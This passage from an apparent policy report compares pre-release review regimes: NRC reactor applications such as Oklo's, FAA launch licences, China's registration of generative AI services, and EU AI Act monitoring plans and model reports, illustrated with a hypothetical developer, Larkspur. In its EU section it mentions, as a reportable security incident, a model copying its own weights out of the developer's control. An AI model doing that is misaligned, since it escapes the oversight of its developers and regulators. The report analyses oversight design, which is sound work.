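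In a December 2020 letter, Oklo argued that the NRC had built its rules over decades around light-water reactors, the common kind cooled by ordinary water, while saying for years that it was ready for other designs. The complaint has some merit, since a list of contents written for one kind of plant may require information about equipment that another kind doesn't have. But by then the NRC had closed its first-step review of which regulations applied. The application failed over questions about Oklo's own methods, and rules written for water-cooled plants hardly prevented Oklo from explaining those. The NRC seems to have the better argument on this point, though the most detailed account of the exchange is its own.

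After the denial, Oklo told POWER that it was eager to keep moving forward with the NRC (*NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor*, 2022). Co-founder Caroline Cochran said NRC staff had described a way for the company to supply more information and continue.

The NRC now has a financial reason to be stricter about which applications it accepts. Under its *Office Instruction LIC-118*, a fixed cap applies to the fees for a complete application accepted on or after 1 October 2026. If staff accept an incomplete application and then spend a year obtaining the missing information, the agency may have to absorb some of the cost.

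### Launch licences and the 180-day clock

The FAA still uses roughly the standard that the NRC gave up in 2014. Under the eCFR's *License Application Procedures*, it accepts a launch application that is "complete enough" for its staff to start work and rejects one that is too incomplete or indefinite for them to begin evaluating. When it rejects an application, it must give each reason and state what the applicant has to do, and it may keep the application in the meantime. Acceptance does not mean that the application is complete, and the FAA can ask for anything else it needs to judge public safety.

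The FAA's draft revision of *Guidance on Submitting an Application for a Part 450 Vehicle Operator License* describes this screening as a "yes or no" check with no judgment of quality. The applicant must respond to every requirement in the launch rules, but can write "pending submission" for material due later. Before accepting the application, however, the FAA must approve the applicant's methods for five items, including the calculation of risk to the public and the reliability of the flight safety system.

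Congress gave the FAA 180 days to decide on a launch licence but did not say how to count them (Ground Based Space Matters, *For Whom the Clock Starts, For Whom it Stops, and Tolling*, 2017). The FAA's regulations start the clock when the agency accepts the application and pause it if missing information prevents the review from continuing. If the FAA still misses the deadline, it has to tell the applicant in writing what is outstanding, and the applicant cannot launch in the meantime.

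Pausing the clock is a compromise between the two clocks in the earlier Larkspur example, where the regulator had 90 days, asked for the missing plan on day 20 and received it on day 80. If the regulator accepts the application on day 0 and pauses the clock on day 20, it has 70 days left when the plan arrives, so the deadline moves to day 150. Larkspur bears the 60-day delay it caused, but the regulator does not get a new 90 days.

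The FAA's clock is weak because the agency controls when it starts and pauses. The agency approves the five methods before accepting an application. It says this approval may take "an extended period of time", none of which counts towards the 180 days. An agency could therefore meet its deadline on every application while companies waited far longer for a licence. A law with a similar clock would need to limit the time before acceptance, or at least require the agency to publish how long it lasts.

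The meaning of "complete" has also shifted. Under the FAA's *Guidance on Submitting a Complete Enough and Complete Application* (2023), an application was complete once it contained everything on the checklist, even if the contents were inadequate. Under the draft revision, it is complete only once the FAA has finished its evaluation and found that the applicant meets every applicable requirement. The FAA acknowledges in the draft that its terms can be confusing. The confusion may do little harm for launches, because the review clock starts when the FAA accepts an application. But if a law started the clock when an application was "complete", the newer meaning would delay the start until after the review had ended.

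### The mishap plan

A launch applicant must submit a mishap plan, or an equivalent document, describing how it will report, respond to and investigate accidents. The FAA's 2023 checklist breaks the plan into specific items. Staff check, for instance, that it covers:

- who is responsible for what, including reporting
- the deadlines for reports and the contents of the preliminary report
- how the company will preserve data and physical evidence
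- agreements with emergency services and government authorities
- how the company will find root causes and prevent a recurrence
- FAA officials' access to records

For example, the FAA waits until its evaluation to judge whether a reporting deadline is short enough. The company must also show, in its procedures for deciding whether a flight can go ahead, that it will be ready to carry out the mishap plan.

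The FAA evaluates applications in three phases because some documents can be finished only as testing ends and the flight approaches. The mishap plan belongs to the third phase. Applicants should submit third-phase material within 60 days of acceptance, or the FAA may pause the review clock or deny the licence. The FAA can therefore accept an application without a mishap plan, but the missing plan can delay the licence. An AI law could treat monitoring plans the same way without losing much, because the company would still have to choose its trigger levels before release. The company could also use late safety test results to set those levels.

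A mishap plan deals mainly with what happens after something goes wrong. The launch rules cover earlier decisions separately, especially in the "flight commit criteria", the conditions that must hold before a rocket may fly. These cover matters such as weather and the state of safety-critical systems, and the FAA wants them to leave no ambiguity in the decision. The company can submit a fixed list, which it may not change without a licence modification. It can instead submit a template with blanks for the numbers, if it states the source of each number and supplies a filled-in example.

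The template partly answers the objection that a detailed checklist fixes too much in advance. Larkspur could leave blank the number of flagged accounts that triggers a suspension, say which test result will determine it, and show the calculation for its previous model. A reviewer could check that all three were there. The number could then change with each model while the rule for setting it stayed the same.

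### Meetings and staged filings

Neither agency can write a full checklist for a technology it has not seen. In its 2023 guidance, the FAA expects innovation to bring "new and unforeseen" risks to public safety. Its checklist therefore requires the applicant to identify any unique hazard that the rules don't cover and show how it will protect the public, or state that there is none. Applicants know their vehicles best, but they can easily answer "none", and the FAA can't tell from a yes-or-no screening whether that is true.

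Both agencies therefore rely on pre-application meetings, which are optional at the NRC and compulsory at the FAA. Oklo's case shows that these meetings are not enough by themselves. Its discussions with the NRC began in 2016 and covered subjects from core design to security (NRC, 2020). Yet the agency later called them "very limited", because Oklo had not used the staff's feedback in its application and had changed parts of the design after the discussions. Oklo had even tried out an industry method for selecting accidents and classifying equipment, but it used a different method in its application. The NRC later endorsed a version of the first method. The FDA had the same experience with drug companies that ignored its advice.

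The NRC offers applicants a voluntary "readiness assessment" before they file. According to the NRC's *NRR Office Instruction LIC-116*, these assessments lead to better applications, but a good assessment does not guarantee docketing. The FAA's advance approval of a method is more valuable to an applicant because it remains valid as long as the planned operation fits the approved conditions and the applicant applies the method correctly. A company therefore has good reason to stick to what it agreed.

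Staged filing lets a company submit each part of an application when it is ready. Reactor companies can use an older route with separate permits for construction and operation. They can begin building with a preliminary design and submit the final safety analysis when they apply to operate, according to the NRC's *Safety Review of Light-Water Power Reactor Construction Permit Applications* (2022). But the company commits money to a plant before the NRC has reviewed its final design, so it can't be sure the design will be approved. Oklo chose the combined route, which covers construction and operation together, so it had to supply everything at once while its design's basic safety argument was still in dispute.

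Applications can also be split into smaller stages. An applicant for a combined licence can file its environmental and safety information up to six months apart. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019), a think tank, suggested that developers of new designs seek approval for major portions of a plant first and the rest later. The FAA reviews some material in modules, on a timetable agreed with each applicant. It requires a plan for the sequence because it can't approve a safety measure for a vehicle that hasn't been designed yet. The FAA doesn't review a module again after approving it, but the applicant must keep the information accurate.

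A company can also apply for a narrower approval. The FAA allows a launch applicant to base its safety analysis on a single planned flight, which may reduce the initial work, but every new flight profile then needs a licence modification. An AI developer could similarly apply to offer a model to a few hundred testers, with a monitoring plan written for that group, and file a fuller plan before opening the service to everyone. This would suit a new kind of model whose risks the regulator could not yet list, provided the developer did not publish the weights, since it could not withdraw them.

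## China: registering generative AI services before public release

China already requires generative AI services to pass an official check before companies offer them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the check with its provincial offices. It also runs an older procedure for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online. Both procedures are called *bei'an* in Chinese, which means placing something on record. Many companies have to complete both, but only the generative AI check can keep a service off the market.

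### Algorithm filing after launch

The older procedure rests on rules that took effect in March 2022, which Stanford University's DigiChina translated in full as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The rules cover software that personalizes feeds, ranks search results, assigns jobs to workers or generates content. A provider has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a law firm's guide to the filing duty, 王 and 杨 advise companies to read those phrases broadly, because any service that gives information to the public may qualify.

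The provider must file within 10 working days of starting the service. It submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish about the algorithm. If the materials are complete, officials grant the filing within 30 working days and publish a number, which the provider must display. If the materials are incomplete, officials don't grant the filing and must tell the provider why within the same period.

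On paper, this rule tests only whether a filing is complete, while the American rules also set other tests. But it can't delay a release. Suppose Larkspur launches a service in China, waits the full 10 working days and then files without a self-assessment report. Officials may take another six weeks to reject the filing. By then the service will have been running for eight weeks, and the rule on incomplete filings doesn't require Larkspur to switch it off.

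The penalties are mild too. Unless another law sets different penalties, a provider that violates the filing requirement gets a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the violation by a deadline. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. They can also cancel a filing that a provider obtained with false materials. In the terms of the four legal positions, algorithm filing is a notification made after release.

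### From the provincial office to the national one

The newer procedure grew out of interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies from the city of Guangzhou (广州市工业和信息化局), restates the central duty: a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and complete algorithm filing under the 2022 rules.

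In practice, officials have to agree before a service launches, although that duty, as the guide words it, doesn't require this. Companies must register a generative AI service before they can offer it to consumers, according to Financial Express' *Apple Intelligence gets regulatory nod in China*, which relays a Reuters report. The power to block a release therefore seems to come at least as much from how the CAC applies the measures as from their wording.

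The Guangzhou guide describes the route step by step:

1. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office and receives a form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and prepares test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests on the model.
4. If the service passes, the provincial office sends the file to the CAC.
5. The CAC reviews the documents again and does its own technical review.
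6. If the service passes again, the CAC issues a registration number.

A company that fails at the provincial office has to revise its documents or adjust the model in response to the office's comments and resubmit. One that fails at the national level has to start the registration over. The guide sets no deadline for either office.

The guide also has no separate completeness review. Officials read the documents and test the model in the same step, so a company that forgot its keyword list gets the same result as one whose model gives forbidden answers, even though adding the list could take a day and fixing the model might take months. Guangzhou's guide is not national law, and other provinces may sort out missing documents informally before the review begins.

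Many products are exempt from most of these requirements. An application that only calls a model the CAC has already registered, for example through an API, needs a local registration but no security assessment report. A similar exemption in an AI licensing law would keep the regulator from being flooded with near-identical applications, as FDA was with e-cigarettes.

### What a company has to submit

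The company describes its service, algorithm, training data and content moderation. It also supplies its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords, test questions and security assessment report. Officials get test accounts with and without the company's added moderation, so they can see what the model does on its own and how much the filters contribute.

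A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should cover. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and, according to its introduction, supports registration, testing and evaluation. The English version is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks in generated content, and most of its figures refer to that list.

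| Item | Requirement | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Main text |
| Answers to test questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Main text |
| Filtered training data | At least 96% acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 items, and 98% in an automated check of a tenth of the data | Appendix |
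| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | Appendix |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, with at least 1,000 drawn for each test | Appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 in the bank; the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 in the bank; the model refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 | Appendix |

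The appendix is marked "for reference", so only the first two figures are strict requirements. CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

Figures like these make the completeness check easy. An official can count keywords and questions without knowing anything about AI, and a developer can do the same before applying. But the figures may not measure safety well, because the 90% pass rate is an average over all the risks and the standard requires as few as 50 questions on some of the most serious ones. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. A regulator of frontier models would need a separate pass mark for each risk, because a single kind of failure may matter more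 than all the others together.

### Monitoring after release

Several of the standard's requirements concern a service that is already running. The provider must:

- monitor what users type in, to catch attacks on the model and attempts to steal data
- test the service regularly, have emergency measures ready and deal promptly with any safety problem it finds
- repeat its own safety assessment after an important update to the model
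- give the public a way to complain, with rules and a time limit for handling complaints
- tell users that it will take measures such as suspending service if they repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content, or do so a certain number of times in one day
- employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service

Together these come fairly close to a monitoring plan. The rule on suspending users includes the signal, level and action that Larkspur's plan needed, and it lets the provider choose the level. But a monitoring plan also needs a person with authority to act, and the standard doesn't require a provider to name anyone who decides what to do in an emergency, although it does require one to name someone in charge of intellectual property in its training data.

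The standard is also much vaguer about monitoring than about testing. It requires 10,000 keywords but sets no deadline for responding to an attack. An evaluator assesses monitoring by checking that the provider has documents covering input monitoring, attack detection, regular testing and emergency measures, along with records of the work. If everything is there, the service complies. Larkspur's slow Monday plan would probably pass, and a page of promises with the right headings might too if nobody asked for the records. Before launch, a provider can presumably show only records from its own trials.

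Rules on AI services that imitate human companions go further by covering every stage of a service. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that the rules, announced in April 2026, call for clear security requirements at each stage, including upgrades and shutdown. The rules took effect in July.

### Registrations up to October 2026

By 31 October 2026, companies had registered 1,245 generative AI services nationally and another 955 applications locally, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these are counts of services, not of models or companies.

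The registry is growing faster. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the national total at 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 from that year. The CAC added 497 more in the first ten months of 2026. Beijing's city government said in February that it had cut the average filing time to two months by advising companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). FDA takes about that long just to decide whether to begin reviewing a drug. But the Beijing figure comes from officials promoting their own service, and an average over finished filings would leave out the companies still waiting.

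In 2026 the CAC also began to register services that run on the phone itself. It announced seven in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, and the September and October additions included three more. The standard has extra rules for these services, which the provider can't monitor as easily. The phone must keep safety logs, and it must fetch new keyword lists and security settings whenever it goes online.

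The same bulletin reports that the first stage of a clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, over ten times the number of nationally registered services. The total doesn't show how many of those products should have been registered but weren't, but it suggests that the CAC relies heavily on enforcement after release and doesn't expect registration to catch every problem.

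Registration is for services offered to the public, so it does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. Publishing a model's weights involves a different ministry, the Commerce Ministry. 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. MiniMax said it had registered with the Commerce Ministry under the rules on technology exports. The ministry had just proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

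### What the checks are for

China's experience counters the common objection to approval regimes that no regulator could keep up with AI. The CAC and its provincial offices have handled well over a thousand services, and the industry has kept growing. ABC Color cites an official count of more than 700 million generative AI users in China by mid-2026.

But the checks are mostly about what a model says. The first group of risks in the standard begins with inciting people to subvert state power and includes harming the national image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals' rights. No item mentions helping people build biological weapons or break into computers, or a model acting outside its developer's control, although a catch-all for content prohibited by law might cover some of this. The list of questions that a model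 should answer also serves a political purpose. It covers China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass the checks by having its model refuse every sensitive question.

A regulator with other priorities could use the same method with different questions, though they would be harder to write. Anyone can tell from reading an answer whether it insults the nation, but it takes an expert to judge whether laboratory instructions would work, and some dangerous abilities show up only when a model carries out a long task with tools.

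The process's lack of openness is less worth copying. The CAC's notice gives totals for successful registrations but none for refusals. Apple's experience shows how unpredictable the process can be for an applicant. The company began sending parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, to the Chinese authorities in early 2025. They suspended the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, and registered the service only in July 2026. The registered version uses models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu, in a market where most foreign models are officially unavailable. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay had to do with safety, missing documents or trade. Apple later completed a further filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*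 (2026).

Chinese legal scholars have made related complaints about algorithm filing. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that lawyers still disagree about the legal nature of a filing, and argues for treating it as a matter of record, which would give officials little basis for refusing a complete one. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a study of filing for generative AI, criticizes the authorities for not fully performing their own duties. It proposes that the law confirm that they must accept materials, check that they meet procedural requirements and tell the applicant what to correct. The 2022 rules already require officials to give reasons for a refusal, but companies need those reasons more in the newer procedure, where a refusal keeps the service off the market.

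## European Union: monitoring plans for high-risk systems and model reports for frontier models

Chinese officials test an AI service before the public can use it. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), most companies instead check their own products before release, and the authorities can check them afterwards.

The EU AI Act requires a monitoring plan for each high-risk AI system, meaning one with a sensitive use such as screening job applicants or recognizing faces. It does not require a monitoring plan for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the frontier models. However, developers of these models that signed a voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a model report, which describes one model's risks and safeguards. The AI Office is the department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose models.

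### What the monitoring plan must cover

The company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, must monitor the system in use and base the monitoring on a written plan. The European Commission's *Article 72*, the amended text of the provision, sets out what the monitoring has to do:

- collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, "actively and systematically"
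- let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which cover subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and security
- analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, where that is relevant

The data can come from the provider's customers or other sources, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces. The amount of monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

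Unlike the American drug regulation, the Act requires providers to monitor their systems as well as describe the monitoring. The description belongs in the technical documentation, where a provider shows that its system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine groups of contents for this documentation, and the ninth is a detailed description of the monitoring system, including the plan.

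But neither text lists what the plan must contain. Suppose Larkspur sells a system that ranks job applicants. In its plan, Larkspur promises to gather feedback from employers and review the system's accuracy regularly, but doesn't name a signal to monitor, a level that would trigger action, or a person with authority to act. An official could object that this is hardly a "detailed description", but could not point to a required item that is missing. The same annex requires the responsible people to date and sign test reports, so lawmakers could easily have required a name in the monitoring plan too.

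Annex IV also has a counterpart to FDA's change control plans for medical devices. If a provider has decided in advance how its system will change, the file must describe the changes and explain how the system will keep complying.

### Who checks the plan before a system goes on sale

For most high-risk systems, nobody outside the provider reads the monitoring plan before the system goes on sale. The provider checks its own system and documentation, signs a declaration that both comply, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database. The database entry does not include the monitoring plan, which the provider keeps with its technical documentation and must show to a national authority on request.

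According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside checks, at least at first, because professional certifiers had much less experience with the risks of software that ranks job applicants or grades exams than with the safety of physical products. This argument is reasonable, since an inexperienced certifier may add cost without catching many problems, but it is weaker for a completeness check, which needs no special expertise.

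Biometric systems are one of two groups that may need an outside check. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or are meant to recognize their emotions. According to SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a provider that has applied the EU's technical standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, can choose between checking itself and using an outside body. Otherwise, it must use an outside body. The standards are running late, so more of these providers may need an outside body at first than lawmakers expected.

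The other group is products that already need a safety certificate under another EU law, as many medical devices do. The body that certifies the product assesses the AI requirements as part of the same procedure. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid using an outside body by applying technical standards, the manufacturer may still do so after adding a high-risk AI component, but only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

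The outside checkers are called notified bodies, and many are private companies that the provider chooses and pays. For a biometric system, the notified body examines the technical documentation and can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the system does not comply, the body must refuse the certificate and give its reasons, and the provider can't sell it. The body must also tell other notified bodies about the refusal, which makes it harder for the provider to find a more lenient one. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the public authority that supervises the market takes the notified body's place, according to *Article 43* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

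This is full approval, and a missing monitoring plan could block a sale. But the Act has no separate completeness review and no deadline for the review, so the notified body can respond to a missing plan in the same kind of letter as a weak one. Small and medium-sized companies can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept but the Commission still has to draw up.

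In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to make the AI Office responsible for some of the checks before sale. This applies when a system needs an outside check and the same company or group of companies built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must hand the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them. Exceptions include AI in products such as medical devices, and systems supplied by police and border authorities.

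If Larkspur built an emotion-recognition system on its own model, for example, it might have to apply to the Commission and wait for the result. This is the AI Office's clearest power to block a product before its release, but it does not cover the underlying model or an ordinary chat service built on that model.

For everything else, authorities check after the sale. If an authority finds that a provider has no technical documentation available, it must order the provider to correct this, and if the provider does not, it must restrict the system or take it off the market. Fines for breaching a provider's main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority has to look at the file first, and it may have no reason to do so until something goes wrong.

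### The template that became voluntary

To remedy the vague content of monitoring plans, the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026, with a list of the elements every plan had to include. An official could have used that list to identify an empty plan without judging its quality, as FDA's device checklists eventually allowed.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to adopt the binding template. The Commission must instead publish guidance on the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, including a template that providers need not use. According to the preamble, one reason for the change is to give providers the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organizations. The Commission made the same argument for its proposal, which it presented as part of a wider effort to reduce burdens on business.

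The EU could have required the list of elements and left their content to the provider. The argument against a single form has some force, because the same article covers an exam-grading system and a tool for assessing credit, and one form for both might produce pages of irrelevant answers. But every monitoring plan can include a signal, a level and a person with authority to act, whatever the system does. Because the whole template is voluntary, a provider can leave out any of these without clearly breaking the law.

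The voluntary template may still matter in practice, because notified bodies will need something to compare plans with, and a provider that follows the Commission's form will find it easier to defend its choices. National guidance can also help. For example, the guide to technical documentation from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, covers the monitoring system. But neither the template nor such guidance gives officials a list of items whose absence is grounds for refusal.

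### New dates, and systems that escape the rules

The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a sensitive use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. If the Commission publishes its guidance on the last permitted day, providers of systems with sensitive uses will have three months to write their monitoring plans.

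The duty to monitor is formally already in force. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates it to 2 August 2026, because the EU did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But for now the duty covers almost nothing, because the provisions that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check don't apply until the later dates.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterward. The Omnibus explains that selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Larkspur could put its hiring tool on sale in November 2027 and go on selling it for years without a monitoring plan, provided that it didn't significantly change the design. Software companies often change their designs,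 so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but someone will have to decide which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

Exempting older systems spares the EU a flood of files like the one FDA faced with e-cigarettes, but it leaves some systems unmonitored.

Providers will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. These include deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. If the AI Office supervises the system, it receives the report first.

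Unlike the monitoring plan requirement, the duty to report incidents comes with a deadline for the regulator. But a company can report only the incidents it notices, and it is less likely to notice them if its monitoring plan is empty.

### Notifying the Commission about a frontier model

The rules for frontier models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk on other grounds. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer files the notification through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform for such documents.

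Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training ends, so the notification may arrive months before release. Officials learn from it that a powerful model is coming, but they learn very little about the model's safety, because the notification is meant to establish which rules apply. The developer may argue that its model is an exception to the systemic-risk category. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in that category, but the developer can still release it.

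According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the developer must then also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act also requires technical documentation, but the developer has to give it to the AI Office only on request. None of these provisions mentions a monitoring plan. Some monitoring is implied, because a developer can hardly assess the risks of a model in use without it, but the Act doesn't describe that monitoring.

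### What the model report contains

The Code of Practice provides much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from developers and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter contains the requirements for managing systemic risk, according to the security association ASIS International. A company that signs the code agrees to maintain a safety framework and to write a model report for each relevant model it releases.

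The report has five main parts:

- **The model.** The developer describes its architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the developer built it, and how it expects people to use it.
- **The reasons for releasing it.** The developer explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what safety margin it has left. It also describes the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold, and how it reached the decision.
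- **The risk assessment.** This covers the risks the developer identified, its tests and their results, and its safeguards and their limits.
- **Outside reports.** The developer includes reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. If no independent evaluator took part, it explains why.
- **Wider changes in risk.** The developer explains whether the model changes the general picture of risk, for instance by revealing a new way to make models more capable.

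An official could check most of this list without much expertise, for example by confirming that a report includes either an outside evaluation or an explanation of why there isn't one. The list is more specific than anything the Act requires of a monitoring plan for a hiring tool.

The second part comes closest to what a monitoring plan needs. Larkspur might write that it considers its model safe to release because its filters stop nearly all attempts to plan a break-in, and that this would no longer hold if users found a reliable way around them. Larkspur would then have named a condition that should make it reconsider. But the Code does not require Larkspur to state the condition as a number, or to say what it will do if the condition is met.

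The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the developer releases the model. A developer acting in good faith can take a short extra period to finish the report if it immediately sends an interim version containing the reasons for release and the wider changes in risk. FDA similarly accepts minor parts of a drug application late, but it receives them while the drug is still off the market, whereas the AI Office may receive test results when the public is already using the model.

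There is a good case for allowing the delay. Developers often run tests until shortly before release, and requiring a finished report by then might encourage them to test less or stop earlier. The interim report also makes developers commit to their main argument in writing before they know how the public will use the model. But the test results are the evidence for that argument, and officials can't do much with it until they have the results.

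The developer must update the report when it has grounds to think its reasons for release no longer hold. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at regular intervals. The AI Office receives the report with no redactions except those required by national security law. It therefore sees more than the public does, and more than it would under the publication laws of American states such as California.

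### Monitoring and incident reports under the Code

Signatories of the Code agree to monitor their models after release to find out whether the risks have become unacceptable and whether the model report needs an update. The Code suggests methods and leaves the choice to the developer. A developer can collect feedback from users, pay people who find flaws, log usage in ways that protect privacy, watch public malware databases and social media for signs of misuse, and track breaches of its terms of use.

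Signatories also agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. This should help them find problems the developer missed. Few monitoring requirements in other industries go this far, and a regulator listing the elements of a monitoring plan would do well to include such access.

The Code does not call for a separate monitoring plan. A signatory's monitoring arrangements may be spread across its safety framework, its model report and its internal procedures. The framework, for instance, sets out points at which the developer will test its models again. An official who wants to know who at Larkspur watches the count of flagged accounts, and what number triggers a suspension, may therefore have to piece the answer together or ask.

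The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track and document incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm group act legal, quotes this wording and describes the Commission's template for the reports. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should remove one reason for companies not to report.

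The Code adds fixed reporting deadlines, which are shorter for the most serious events, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers serious security breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights or a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. After the first report, the developer sends further reports until it has resolved the incident.

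This part of the Code is more specific than the part on monitoring because it sets out both an event and a deadline. But it concerns harm that has already happened, and a monitoring plan should also cover warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt.

### Can the AI Office stop a release?

The AI Office cannot prevent a release by refusing to accept an incomplete model report, because neither the Act nor the Code requires the developer to wait for the Office's acceptance. The developer sends the report and releases the model, and the Office reads the report when it can.

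Suppose Larkspur notifies the Commission in March that its next model will cross the threshold. On 1 June it releases the model and sends its report, but the risk assessment section contains only headings. Officials notice on 8 June and ask for the missing material by the end of the month. Larkspur sends a few more pages of generalities. The Office then has to decide whether to ask again, test the model itself or demand some other measure, and even if it moves quickly, the public will have used the model all summer.

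The Office has known about the model since March, so it could try to act sooner. It could ask for documentation during training, and Larkspur's duty to assess the risks begins before the release. But the model report is not due until the release on 1 June, so it cannot be overdue before then. To prevent the launch, an official would have to show that Larkspur was breaching one of the Act's own duties or that the model was too dangerous. Either would require a judgment on the merits, and a missing document would be only part of the evidence.

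Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It exercises most of its powers through the AI Office. The Commission can require a developer to supply information and documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also investigate a model's systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

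The Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores one of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if the developer gives incomplete answers to a formal request for information or refuses access for an evaluation.

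An incomplete report can therefore be expensive even though it does not block the release. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be €1.5 billion, which should be enough to persuade most companies to finish the risk assessment section. However, fines take time, and the Commission has to show that the company was at least negligent. Withdrawing the model is a stronger remedy, unless its weights are already public.

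The Omnibus gives the AI Office another set of powers, over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A chat service is the obvious example. The two sets of powers differ in several ways:

| Power | Over the model | Over a system built on the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | By request, with fines for incomplete answers | By simple request, which the company may decline, or by a binding decision |
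| Examine the product | By evaluating the model, including through its source code | By ordering access and explanations, and inspecting business premises |
| Limit its availability | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Decision to restrict, withdraw or recall the system |
| Impose penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover |

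Officials inspecting a company that runs such a service can copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. They can also order it to preserve documents. The daily penalties suit incomplete files especially well, because the total owed grows until the company supplies what is missing.

But these powers enforce the rules on systems, and the duty to assess systemic risk applies to the model. An ordinary chat service is not a high-risk system, so the Act doesn't require a monitoring plan for it. The AI Office could inspect the chat service to investigate a breach of the rules that do cover it, such as the ban on systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, but not simply to punish Larkspur for an empty model report.

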